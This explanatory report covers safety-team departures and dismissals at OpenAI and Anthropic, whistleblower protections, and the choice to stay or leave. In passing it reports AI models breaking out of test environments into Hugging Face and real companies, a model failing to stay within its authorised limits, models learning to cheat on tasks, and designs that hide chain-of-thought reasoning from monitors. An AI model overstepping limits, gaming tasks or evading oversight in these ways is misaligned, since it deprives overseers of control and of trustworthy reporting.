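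Brundage's AGI Readiness team advised OpenAI on whether the company and the rest of the world were prepared for AGI. When he left in October 2024, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready. OpenAI then spread the team's staff among other departments.

An advisory team is harder to break up without loss than a research team. A researcher can finish an experiment in a new department, but an adviser who joins a product team no longer has the job of telling the company's leaders that they are unprepared, though she may know as much as before.

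According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, OpenAI created the Mission Alignment team to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone. Data Phoenix adds that the team also checked whether OpenAI's internal operations were consistent with that mission. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) calls it the successor to Superalignment, but other reports don't support that. Closing the team may have weakened an internal check, but it probably didn't reduce OpenAI's technical research much.

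Achiam, the team's former leader, was OpenAI's chief futurist and studied how AI would change the world. He announced his departure in July 2026, less than six months after the team closed. The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 reports that he gave no particular reason for leaving and said he could continue to work for safe AGI outside a leading developer.

### The reorganisation of July 2026

Heidecke had run OpenAI's safety systems since 2024. The Next Web relays a Wired report that he was leaving after a reorganisation that put safety and research under one leader. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would now report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain became interim head of safety systems. According to Wong in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, Glaese had previously been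 head of alignment, so she was already familiar with safety work.

Chen argued that safety staff should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. A tester who works alongside the people training a model might notice in the second week that it has learned to cheat on its tasks, when the training is still easy to change. If she first saw the model a week before launch, fixing the same problem could take months of work.

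Critics replied that a safety team inside the research organisation has less independence and less power to delay a product. Glaese now answers for research progress as well as safety, so a tester who wants a delay has to persuade someone who also has reasons to avoid one. After the Columbia accident, investigators advised NASA to separate the two responsibilities. Chen and his critics could both be right, since OpenAI may now find more problems early but be less likely to stop a launch at a late stage.

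The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026). The company gave ETV Bharat the same answer (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when Constantin added the denial.

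In both accounts, senior staff are in charge of separate subjects, such as biological and cyber risks. OpenAI adds that they all report to Jain, whom it now calls head of safety. The dispute is largely about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

Constantin's main concern is that no single team now looks at all of a model's risks together. Suppose a new model is slightly better than the last one at biology, hacking and improving other AI systems. Three specialists might each find the change in their own subject acceptable, while someone who looked at all three might worry about what the model could do by combining them. Jain could do that combined review if she has the time and the authority.

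### Symptom, cause or both

A company that starts to care less about safety may cut a team's budget, which may drive people out. In that case, the work would have suffered even if everyone had stayed. But a company can also lose people it badly wanted to keep, and find that nobody else can do their work. Both can happen together when budget cuts drive out half a team and the other half can't do the work without them.

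A hypothetical team runs 40 tests on each new model in December. The company halves the team's budget in January, and by April the team runs only 24. Half its members resign in May, and by July it runs 18. A reporter who compared December with July might blame the resignations for all 22 lost tests, but 16 were lost before anyone left. The resignations may have caused the loss of the other six, or the budget cut may have taken a while to have its full effect.

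Dated budget records would be among the most useful evidence. If a team's share of computing power fell before its members began to leave, the company had probably already made the team's work a lower priority. If the company kept the budget intact and tried hard to fill the empty posts, the departures themselves more likely harmed the work.

More time for testing would also help, especially right after people leave. When a developer loses half its testers, testing takes longer, and the company's leaders decide whether to postpone a launch until the remaining testers finish or launch on schedule with fewer tests.

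Publications take longer to reflect departures, because a paper may appear a year after its experiments. A team can therefore seem productive long after its best researchers have left. Counting only papers whose lead authors still work at the company would give a better picture. Missed commitments are easier to date if the company worded them precisely. The meaning of the 20% pledge, for example, depends heavily on a few words.

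The reported order of events suggests that the resignations from OpenAI's Superalignment team were at first a symptom of the team's problems. The team was short of chips before its leaders resigned, and Leike gave that as one of his complaints. The resignations may then have done further harm by giving OpenAI a reason, or an opportunity, to close the team.

Salib (2024), a law professor, argued in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* that people who believed the danger from AI was serious would leave OpenAI only if it was clear that the company had abandoned safety work. He thought OpenAI was arguably the best place in the world to work on AI safety, because it had the most advanced models and enormous resources. He also considered whether OpenAI might have found its safety team obsolete, but rejected this because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to well-paid, prestigious work on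 making models more capable.

The argument is weakest in assuming that Leike and Sutskever had no comparable place to go. Leike could have chosen Anthropic because he thought it would support his research better, without believing that OpenAI had given up on safety. Sutskever's reasons are less clear. He had been involved in the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and Goldman writes that he seemed to disappear from view after Altman returned. He might have left even if his team had received all the chips it requested.

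The other cases fit neither explanation neatly. OpenAI closed Mission Alignment while its staff were still there, so their leaving can't have caused the closure. Brundage's exit and the end of his team came so close together that the order is little help in telling which caused which. Heidecke's departure and the reorganisation became public together. He may have left because of the reorganisation, or OpenAI may have reorganised because he was leaving.

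A wider shake-up could also explain part of what happened in 2026. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that OpenAI had also lost Sandhini Agarwal, who had previously led safety teams, and Chloé Bakalar, its head of ethics. But three executives who did not run safety teams left around the same time: its second-in-command, its former chief operating officer and its chief revenue officer. One source told Axios that the departures were an overdue removal of underperforming leaders. That source may have been defending the company, but a shake-up before a stock-market listing would remove people from many departments, whatever OpenAI thought of safety.

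### Signs that the work continued

OpenAI has replaced some of the people it lost. It hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness. After the summer's changes he stayed to work on AI systems that can improve themselves, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*. Jain had led safety teams at OpenAI before she took over from Heidecke, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization*. These appointments suggest that OpenAI still wanted experienced people in the jobs, but they don't show whether the replacements have as much authority as their predecessors.

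The company also launched a fellowship in April 2026 for outside researchers to do independent safety work. It continued to publish safety reports, including the ones Robinson oversaw. A safety report can show which tests a developer ran and what it found, but readers usually have to compare it with earlier reports to find out which tests the developer dropped.

OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence. In September, Reuters (2026) relayed in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that the company had dropped plans for an October release after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. So more than two months after Heidecke's exit became public, OpenAI still had people who could find a serious problem and leaders willing to give up a launch because of it. The delay also came before release, as Robinson's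 criticism of the company's trial-and-error approach implies it should.

One shelved model can't show that OpenAI's testing is as good as it used to be. If a weakened team misses a flaw, the company releases the model and there is no difficult decision for the public to hear about. OpenAI's leaders also had unusually strong reasons for caution, because the company's models had broken into Hugging Face two months earlier. A fairer test would be whether they shelve a flawed model after a year without such an incident.

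### Where the leavers' knowledge went

Much of the safety work moved to competitors with the people who left. Leike and Vallone took theirs to Anthropic, and Lilian Weng, who ran safety systems at OpenAI before Heidecke, joined Murati's start-up, Thinking Machines Lab. Scandinaro's move brought knowledge in the other direction.

A move like Leike's to Anthropic may do the field little harm. It may even help if he does the same research there with more chips, since other developers can use whatever he publishes. But some knowledge is useful only where a person acquired it. A tester who knows the quirks of one company's models can't take those models to a new job, and she will probably have to keep what she knows about them confidential. Nurses' experience was similarly hard to transfer from one hospital ward to another.

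Someone who moves to an outside evaluator, as Benton did, may be able to use more of that experience. A former insider is more likely to know which questions to ask, such as whether a supposedly closed test environment had an internet connection. They may also find it harder to be strict with former colleagues, so an evaluator might sensibly keep new recruits from testing their old employer's models for a while.

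Governments have also recruited from AI developers. In April 2024 the US Commerce Department named Paul Christiano, who had led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, as head of AI safety at its AI Safety Institute. Brundage instead helped found a non-profit that presses developers to meet high safety standards, according to 鉅亨網.

These moves spread expertise more widely, but the teams that lost it don't get it back. A government institute can advise on a developer's tests and may be allowed to run some of its own, but it usually has less access than the company's staff, who can look at a model every day during training.

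### The public effects of Coxon's resignation

Coxon gave the public far less technical knowledge than Leike gave Anthropic, but he reached many more people. His post drew more than 115 million views, though that figure can count the same person several times and includes many people who scrolled past without reading.

Replies from Anthropic's own staff made his warning harder to dismiss. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, wrote, "Jacob is correct here." Marks added that researchers have no reliable way to align AI systems, only methods that "nudge" them towards better behaviour. He also pointed to models from several developers that had recently broken out of test environments and into real companies, incidents that readers could check for themselves without relying on a forecast.

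Hubinger's estimate of the danger, more than 10% within the next decade, was less unusual than it may have sounded. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, or 10% when asked specifically about humans losing control of advanced systems. Hubinger's figure is still more alarming because the survey set no time limit.

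This level of concern was familiar, but it was surprising that senior staff at Anthropic, which had mostly escaped this kind of criticism, expressed it publicly while still working there. Without their replies, Anthropic's defenders could have treated Coxon as one unhappy employee who had been there only four months.

It is much harder to show that the post changed what any company did. The employees' letter calling for tools to slow AI development came out in July, before Coxon resigned on 7 September. OpenAI and Anthropic had already paused some work after their models took unauthorised actions. The day after his post, OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra.

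On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace of development in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Altman said he agreed. The timing is weak evidence that Coxon's resignation prompted them, because the break-ins and the employees' letter had already given both men reasons to speak. Amodei may have been working on the essay for weeks. Dated drafts, or an account from someone who helped him write it, could show whether the resignation changed his plans.

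## What does it cost an employee to object to a safety decision?

An employee who objects to a safety decision at an AI developer risks losing their job and any unvested shares. American law offers little protection unless the danger is extreme or the company has broken a law. Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to take vested shares from departing employees. Objecting in a large group is safer, but the most powerful staff protest so far brought back a chief executive whom the board had removed.

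### Exit contracts

Vested shares normally belong to an employee for good, but Vox reported in May 2024 that departing OpenAI employees could lose theirs if they refused to sign a release. The release required them never to criticise the company and not to reveal that this non-disparagement agreement existed. OpenAI could also exclude former employees from tender offers, leaving them with no easy way to sell their shares.

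Companies often pay departing employees for their silence, usually with money the employees don't already have. Suppose an engineer leaves with $2 million in vested shares, and her employer offers her $50,000 in severance for a promise not to criticise it. If she refuses, she forgoes the $50,000 but keeps her shares. Under OpenAI's terms, she could have lost the shares by refusing.

Kokotajlo refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) values the vested shares he risked at nearly $2 million. At the time, Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* reported him saying he had given up equity to be able to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press coverage, so he seems to have kept the shares.

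Altman wrote that month that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop", and that OpenAI had never taken any back. The company removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and released former employees from them, except where the clause bound both sides. It told staff that former employees could take part in tender offers, but left the terms somewhat unclear.

Anthropic acknowledged in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had also contained non-disparagement clauses. It said it was removing the clauses and that people who had signed one were free to say so and to criticise the company. The standard terms at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are harder to find out, because companies rarely publish such contracts and a former employee who signed one may not be free to describe it.

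Former employees still have a duty of confidentiality after a company drops these clauses. A former tester can now say that she thought OpenAI's testing was careless, but she may still break her contract if she publishes the test results that convinced her. Sharma had the same difficulty with the two internal documents he wanted to share after leaving Anthropic.

### The dismissals of October 2026

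OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. All three had argued for keeping AI models' reasoning visible. Many current models write out their intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, which staff can read for signs of misbehaviour. By the summer of 2026, people at several developers were discussing designs for models that would reason for longer and write down less of their reasoning.

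Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the non-profit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni shared it with about two dozen OpenAI colleagues and helped write a similar one. He says he sent that version to Greenblatt with company secrets removed, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it.

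Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face. METR had hired Greenblatt to help analyse the logs, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal chat system and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Within weeks, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some of them had set their Signal messages with Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI fired all three in simultaneous meetings.

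OpenAI said on 9 October that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints the full statement, in which research leaders wrote that the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter" the researchers had published, and that OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They gave no details because the company generally keeps employment matters private. A spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

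The company had a real interest in keeping its model designs secret, since a competitor could copy a new one from a good description. Anthropic also tells its staff not to discuss model designs with METR, even though METR otherwise has access much like an employee's. Disappearing messages stop an investigator from checking what someone shared. But Korbak called them a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and if he is right, using them is weak evidence that someone had anything to hide.

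All three researchers deny giving confidential information to anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being The Information's source. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally, without details, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. He added that "talking to METR was my job." Balesni said OpenAI had told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

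Wang's dismissal is the hardest to explain from public information. She says OpenAI told her it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. By her account, she had asked the company to remove her access nearly a year earlier, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself. OpenAI may have objected to something Wang did with the information, but Wang says she didn't share it.

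The three wrote to OpenAI's board and safety committees on 8 October. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* quotes their fear that the company's messages about the firings had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". They asked OpenAI to bring in the outside assessors it had promised, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and let its safety researchers talk freely with others in the field. OpenAI's research leaders replied that they agreed about monitoring and were finalising contracts with assessors. The company later said it had run a pilot with METR and Redwood, although METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share.

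Korbak says colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise concerns. His account needs some caution because it is secondhand and he has a dispute with OpenAI. But it is plausible, because staff don't know what the three did wrong. If OpenAI had said that Korbak sent a particular diagram to Greenblatt, his colleagues could avoid sending diagrams. Without such details, a cautious employee may avoid talking to assessors at all.

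Twenty House Democrats wrote to Altman on 29 October. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), they asked what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else who raised safety concerns, and they wanted answers by 13 November.

The public evidence isn't enough to tell whether OpenAI was punishing dissent or enforcing its rules. It could have done both, by enforcing a real rule only against people whose views it disliked. The best test would be how it treated other employees who used Signal for work. If many of them kept their jobs, retaliation would look more likely. OpenAI's own account would look stronger if it had also fired people who used Signal for sensitive work but had never criticised a safety decision.

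A similar dispute arose after OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of its superalignment team, in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. It fired Pavel Izmailov, who had also worked on the team, on the same grounds. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* could not establish what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

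Aschenbrenner also described an earlier conflict in an interview summarised in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed better protection against espionage, particularly by the Chinese Communist Party. He sent it to the board after a serious security incident, and says HR gave him an official warning for doing so. Investigators later questioned him about his views on safety and security. If his account is accurate, he was reprimanded well before any alleged leak, for informing the board responsible for overseeing the company.

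### Who the law protects

The United States has no general whistleblower law for private companies. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal protections mostly cover reports of specific kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of lawbreaking, though New York's is an exception. This leaves a large gap at AI companies, which can often do dangerous things without breaking any law.

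California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It protects employees of frontier developers whose work includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. The protection covers reports to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the power to investigate. Employees need reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a "catastrophic" risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

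Sayidali and colleagues criticise that threshold as too high, but SB 53 also protects these employees when they report violations of the law. The law requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks, so a tester at one of these companies who finds that it skipped a required test is protected if she reports it, even if she doesn't predict a catastrophe.

An employee who sues must show that her report contributed to her dismissal. The company then needs clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for a legitimate reason. An employer that says only that it lost trust in her might struggle to meet that standard. But few employees know enough about their employer's private discussions to prove that their report contributed, and a lawsuit can take years.

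Coxon spent nearly all of his career training models, so SB 53 would probably not have covered him until his last week at Anthropic, if then. The law would not have protected his public post in any case.

Securities law gives employees another way to object. Anonymous OpenAI employees complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2024, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*. Federal rules forbid companies to stop staff from reporting possible securities violations to the commission. Anthropic's employees have some further protection because the company is listed on the stock market, and the law also covers staff at listed companies who report suspected shareholder fraud internally. That would help an employee who thought the company had misled investors about safety, but not one who thought its plan was dangerous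 but honestly disclosed.

The table shows how a few disclosures by employees in California would probably fare.

| Disclosure | Likely protection in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A safety tester tells the attorney general about a catastrophic danger | SB 53 |
| A safety tester reports that a large developer broke its own safety framework | SB 53 |
| An engineer tells the Securities and Exchange Commission that a developer misled investors about safety | Federal securities law |
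| An engineer with no safety duties reports a catastrophic but lawful danger | Probably none |
| A safety tester reports a lawful danger that might injure ten people | Probably none |
| Any employee gives confidential test results to a reporter, or to an outside assessor without permission | Generally none |

The last row is the most relevant to the October dismissals. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so SB 53 does not treat a conversation with them like a report to a government. Korbak and Balesni might be able to argue that SB 53 protected the concerns they raised with managers, but they would have to connect those concerns to a catastrophic risk or a violation of the law.

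### Proposed federal protection

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would protect more people and more kinds of warnings. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025. It would cover reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company had broken no law. Employees would need only a reasonable belief that the danger existed, and could report it internally or to the government. They would also keep the right to sue, because the bill would override contracts that send such disputes to private arbitration.

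The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) adds that the bill would cover former employees and contractors. Grassley tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November 2026. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators stopped attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, presumably including Grassley's.

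In June, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. If neither version becomes law before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. Democrats will then control both chambers, but the bill hasn't passed so far despite support from both parties.

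Another federal bill could weaken California's protections. The FRONTIER Act would set national safety rules for the most capable models. The office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, says it would bring state frontier safety laws, including California's, under federal control (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By late November, Trahan was rewriting the bill to override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). California's protections would have a better chance of surviving under that version.

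### The EU channel and company policies

In November 2025, the European Union's AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people who work for or with a model developer can anonymously report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. EU rules against retaliation were due to cover such reports from August 2026. A researcher in San Francisco could use the channel too, but her main protection would be anonymity, because the rules would probably do little for her if an American employer found out and fired her.

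Developers also have their own policies on raising concerns. In July 2024, five US senators led by Brian Schatz wrote to OpenAI about its safety practices, and asked about its non-retaliation rules and who receives employees' reports. OpenAI later published its policy. In its summer 2025 index, the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy.

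A published policy makes it easier for employees to hold a company to its promises, but the October dismissals show that it can leave a lot unclear. OpenAI says it welcomes safety concerns and punishes the misuse of sensitive information. An employee who discusses a worrying model design with an outside expert may be both raising a safety concern and misusing sensitive information, and the company decides how to treat the conversation. Korbak has asked for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors. A list of approved topics and messaging apps would remove some of the doubt and help the company prove a real violation.

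### Does fear keep people quiet?

Fear seems to stop some employees from reporting problems, though researchers find it hard to measure how many. Frances Milliken and colleagues interviewed 40 employees for a study published in 2003, and 34 of them (85%) said they had at least once felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was that people might see them as troublemakers. The sample was small and not random, so the 85% can't be applied to other workplaces.

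In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson compared eight hospital nursing units. She expected fewer medication errors in the units with better leadership and teamwork, but those units recorded more. The best explanation was that their nurses were more willing to admit mistakes because they didn't expect punishment. With only eight units, other differences between them could have produced the pattern.

Her result suggests that managers can easily mistake fewer reports for fewer problems. Suppose a safety team notices 20 problems a month and reports 16. After a colleague is dismissed, the team still notices 20 but reports only 10. Its managers would see reports fall by more than a third and might conclude that the company's models had become safer.

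Questionnaires about what people would do may exaggerate the effect of fear. In 2005, Jessica Mesmer-Magnus and Chockalingam Viswesvaran pooled 26 samples covering 18,781 people and found that personal and workplace factors were more closely related to people's intention to report wrongdoing than to whether they reported it. An OpenAI employee who said in a survey that she would never speak to an auditor might still do so if she found something alarming.

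The expected cost of objecting can rise sharply even when the rules don't change. If an engineer with $3 million in unvested shares thinks she has a 2% chance of losing her job if she objects, her expected loss is $60,000 in shares. If her colleagues' dismissal leads her to raise that estimate to 10%, her expected loss becomes $300,000. She will act on these estimates even if both are quite wrong.

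Some people keep quiet because they expect nobody to listen. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Constantin relays the House Democrats' account, based on New York Times reporting, that executives replied that tests had to move fast to keep releases on schedule. There is no sign that OpenAI punished either employee, but colleagues who heard that answer had less reason to take even a small risk by objecting.

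### Objecting together

A company can fire three researchers much more easily than 700. In November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Transformer reports that 95% of staff signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and reinstated him. The threat was credible because Microsoft had offered to hire them all, and Altman was back within days.

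The letter shows that powerful staff don't always favour caution. OpenAI's board had a duty to put the company's mission before profit, and the staff overruled the board in less than a week. Many may have thought it had acted recklessly and explained itself badly. They also had money at stake, because the company was planning a tender offer that an exodus could have ruined. Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and Leike appear not to have signed, though Leike called on the board to resign.

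Signing can be the safer choice when nearly everyone else signs. OpenAI had about 770 employees at the time, and fewer than 40 did not sign, so their colleagues could work out who they were. Some people may have signed mainly to avoid being among them.

Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed the "Right to Warn" letter in June 2024. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They asked developers to drop non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting channels, and accept public warnings from staff if those channels failed. Every signatory who still worked at OpenAI withheld their name, which suggests they thought signing openly was risky even after the company had changed its exit terms.

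The much larger staff letter of July 2026 on slowing AI development, "Pacing the Frontier", was less risky to sign because so many employees signed it. It also asked for an international effort that would bind every developer, so signatories weren't accusing their own employers of misconduct. OpenAI dismissed Wang, one of the signatories, that autumn, but nothing public links her dismissal to the letter.

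More than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that by November 2026, many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful models. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several employees said executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

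OpenAI answered that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed part of the training of a recent model to improve security. Its point about internal models is good, since unreleased models had carried out the attack on Hugging Face. But neither reply addresses the employees' fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety.

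Mills's sources were anonymous, and she doesn't say how many worked at either company, so her report can't show what share of staff agree. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Greg Casar, who led the House Democrats' letter, as saying Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". They would have to give up their anonymity to testify in public, and Grassley's bill has not yet had a vote.

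## Does a worried employee do more for safety by staying or by leaving?

Safety researchers who are hard to replace probably do more good by staying at an AI developer, while people who make its models more capable probably do more good by leaving the industry. Both answers depend on who would take over the job, and nobody has good data on that.

### Exit and voice

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the classic account of this choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and press it to change, which he called voice. Loyal people put up with more before they leave, which gives their complaints time to work.

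Making it easy to leave can weaken pressure for change from within, because the people who care most about quality, and would have complained the loudest, are often the first to go. Washington Monthly illustrates Hirschman's point with failing public schools, which, once private schools opened nearby, lost the parents most likely to push for reform. Hirschman wrote that those who run a "lazy monopoly" might even want to offer a way out to "those whose voice might be uncomfortable".

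AI developers are especially prone to losing their critics because so many other employers want their staff. But a manager can ignore a critic who will never leave. A threat to resign strengthens an objection if the employer believes it and would lose more from the resignation than from giving way. The threat by OpenAI's staff to join Microsoft in November 2023 met both conditions and brought Altman back. A single tester who threatens to resign over a skipped test has much less leverage, unless nobody else can run the tests.

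Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, thinks AI companies are afraid that their staff will decide they are "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talented people. He offers no inside evidence, but the claim is plausible because the companies compete hard for researchers.

### The case for staying

80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) argues that safety researchers can often do better work inside a developer, where they have stronger models, more computing power and better information. People who write a company's safety rules also have access to the staff who must follow them. But the guide warns that individual objections often change nothing, and advises against taking a job mainly to change a company's culture.

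The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help decide what character and values its Claude models should have. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he explained his decision and put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also wrote that no developer had an adequate plan for superintelligence, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone.

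Carlsmith joined anyway because he thinks the world is probably better off with Anthropic than without it. The company can, for example, share safety research on its most advanced models and support regulation, and he judges that such benefits outweigh what it adds to the race. He also thinks an employee can do good at a company that does harm overall. One reader, Greg Colbourn, commented that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic". Carlsmith would accept much of the bleak description, but he was asking whether things would go better if he stayed away.

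Hubinger's public warning also included some reasons for an alignment researcher to stay. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* reports that he described Anthropic as "trying its best" and the risk from current models as low. If he is right, there is still time for research inside the company to help.

Some worried employees also fear that someone less careful would replace them. Anthropic makes a similar argument about itself. In February 2026 it dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks, arguing that less cautious rivals would dominate if it paused alone. The argument is sometimes right, but people can use it to excuse almost any job, since there is nearly always someone worse who might do it.

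### The case for leaving

Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, researched how to train models to use computers, and later led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he argues that the company sped up the race by advancing the most capable AI and pressuring OpenAI and Google to do the same. He thinks it also helped Chinese developers, who could train their own models on its models' answers.

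In his letter, he explains how a concern for safety can justify speed. If Anthropic is more responsible than its competitors, there is a "strong altruistic case for keeping Anthropic ahead", and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to defend. By his account, the company was at first unsure whether to make models more capable at all. It then tried to stay near the frontier without pushing it forward, and eventually came to see pushing it forward as desirable. Carlsmith accepts that Anthropic gave up its early restraint, but he thinks the restraint was genuine because the company sacrificed something for it.

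Zarkesh didn't fully notice his own motivated reasoning until he left. 80,000 Hours similarly warns that a company's staff are mostly sincere but already believe in its decisions. The same caution applies to people who leave, who have their own reasons to believe they were right to go.

Coxon's work probably sped up the race more directly, since he worked on pretraining. 80,000 Hours thinks building larger models does the most to bring forward AI powerful enough to transform society, and that later work such as fine-tuning does less. That ranking dates from 2024, but later stages of training have become more important since. According to The Straits Times, Coxon decided to leave the industry. If he had joined another developer, he would have kept speeding up the race.

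A worried employee can also make a company look safer than it is. Carlsmith concedes that joining Anthropic signals some approval of the company, and he wrote his post partly to show how limited that approval was. But many people who hear that he works there will never read the post.

Employees also give up some freedom to speak. Carlsmith negotiated unusually clear terms with Anthropic. The company must approve what he publishes about his work there, but he can publish other writing without approval as long as he says he speaks only for himself. He still expects some social pressure, and he can't publish confidential information. Someone with terms like his gains less freedom by leaving than someone whose employer checks everything they publish, and both must still protect confidential information after they leave.

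A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, points out that confidentiality can also limit the value of safety research, because a researcher who finds a better way to align models may be unable to take it to another company. The post adds that one more researcher would probably not improve the odds much, because developers spend most of their resources on making models more capable.

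### A comparison with invented numbers

The two sides are disagreeing about the size of a few quantities. Let S be the safety work an employee would do in the next year if she stayed, and C the capability she would add to the company's models. Let S′ and C′ be what her replacement would contribute if she left. Let I be her extra influence on decisions, and F the good she could do by speaking freely outside. The net benefit of staying is then

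(S − S′) + I − (C − C′) − F.

If the total is positive, she should stay.

The numbers in this example are invented. A safety researcher does 10 points of safety work a year and adds 2 points of capability, because better-behaved models are also more useful. A pretraining engineer adds 10 points of capability and does 2 points of safety work, by reporting problems that a less careful engineer would ignore. For each of them, influence is worth 1 point and freedom to speak is worth 2.

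| Employee and replacement | Extra safety work | Influence | Extra capability | Lost freedom to speak | Net benefit of staying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher, equally good replacement | 0 | +1 | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| Safety researcher, no replacement | +10 | +1 | −2 | −2 | +7 |
| Pretraining engineer, equally skilled but less careful replacement | +2 | +1 | 0 | −2 | +1 |
| Pretraining engineer, no replacement | +2 | +1 | −10 | −2 | −9 |

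If the company can easily replace them, it is slightly better for the researcher to leave and for the engineer to stay. If it can't replace them at all, the opposite is true by a wide margin. Most real cases fall in between. With these numbers, the researcher should stay unless her replacement would contribute more than 87.5% as much as she does, and the engineer should leave unless her replacement would add more than 90% as much capability as she does.

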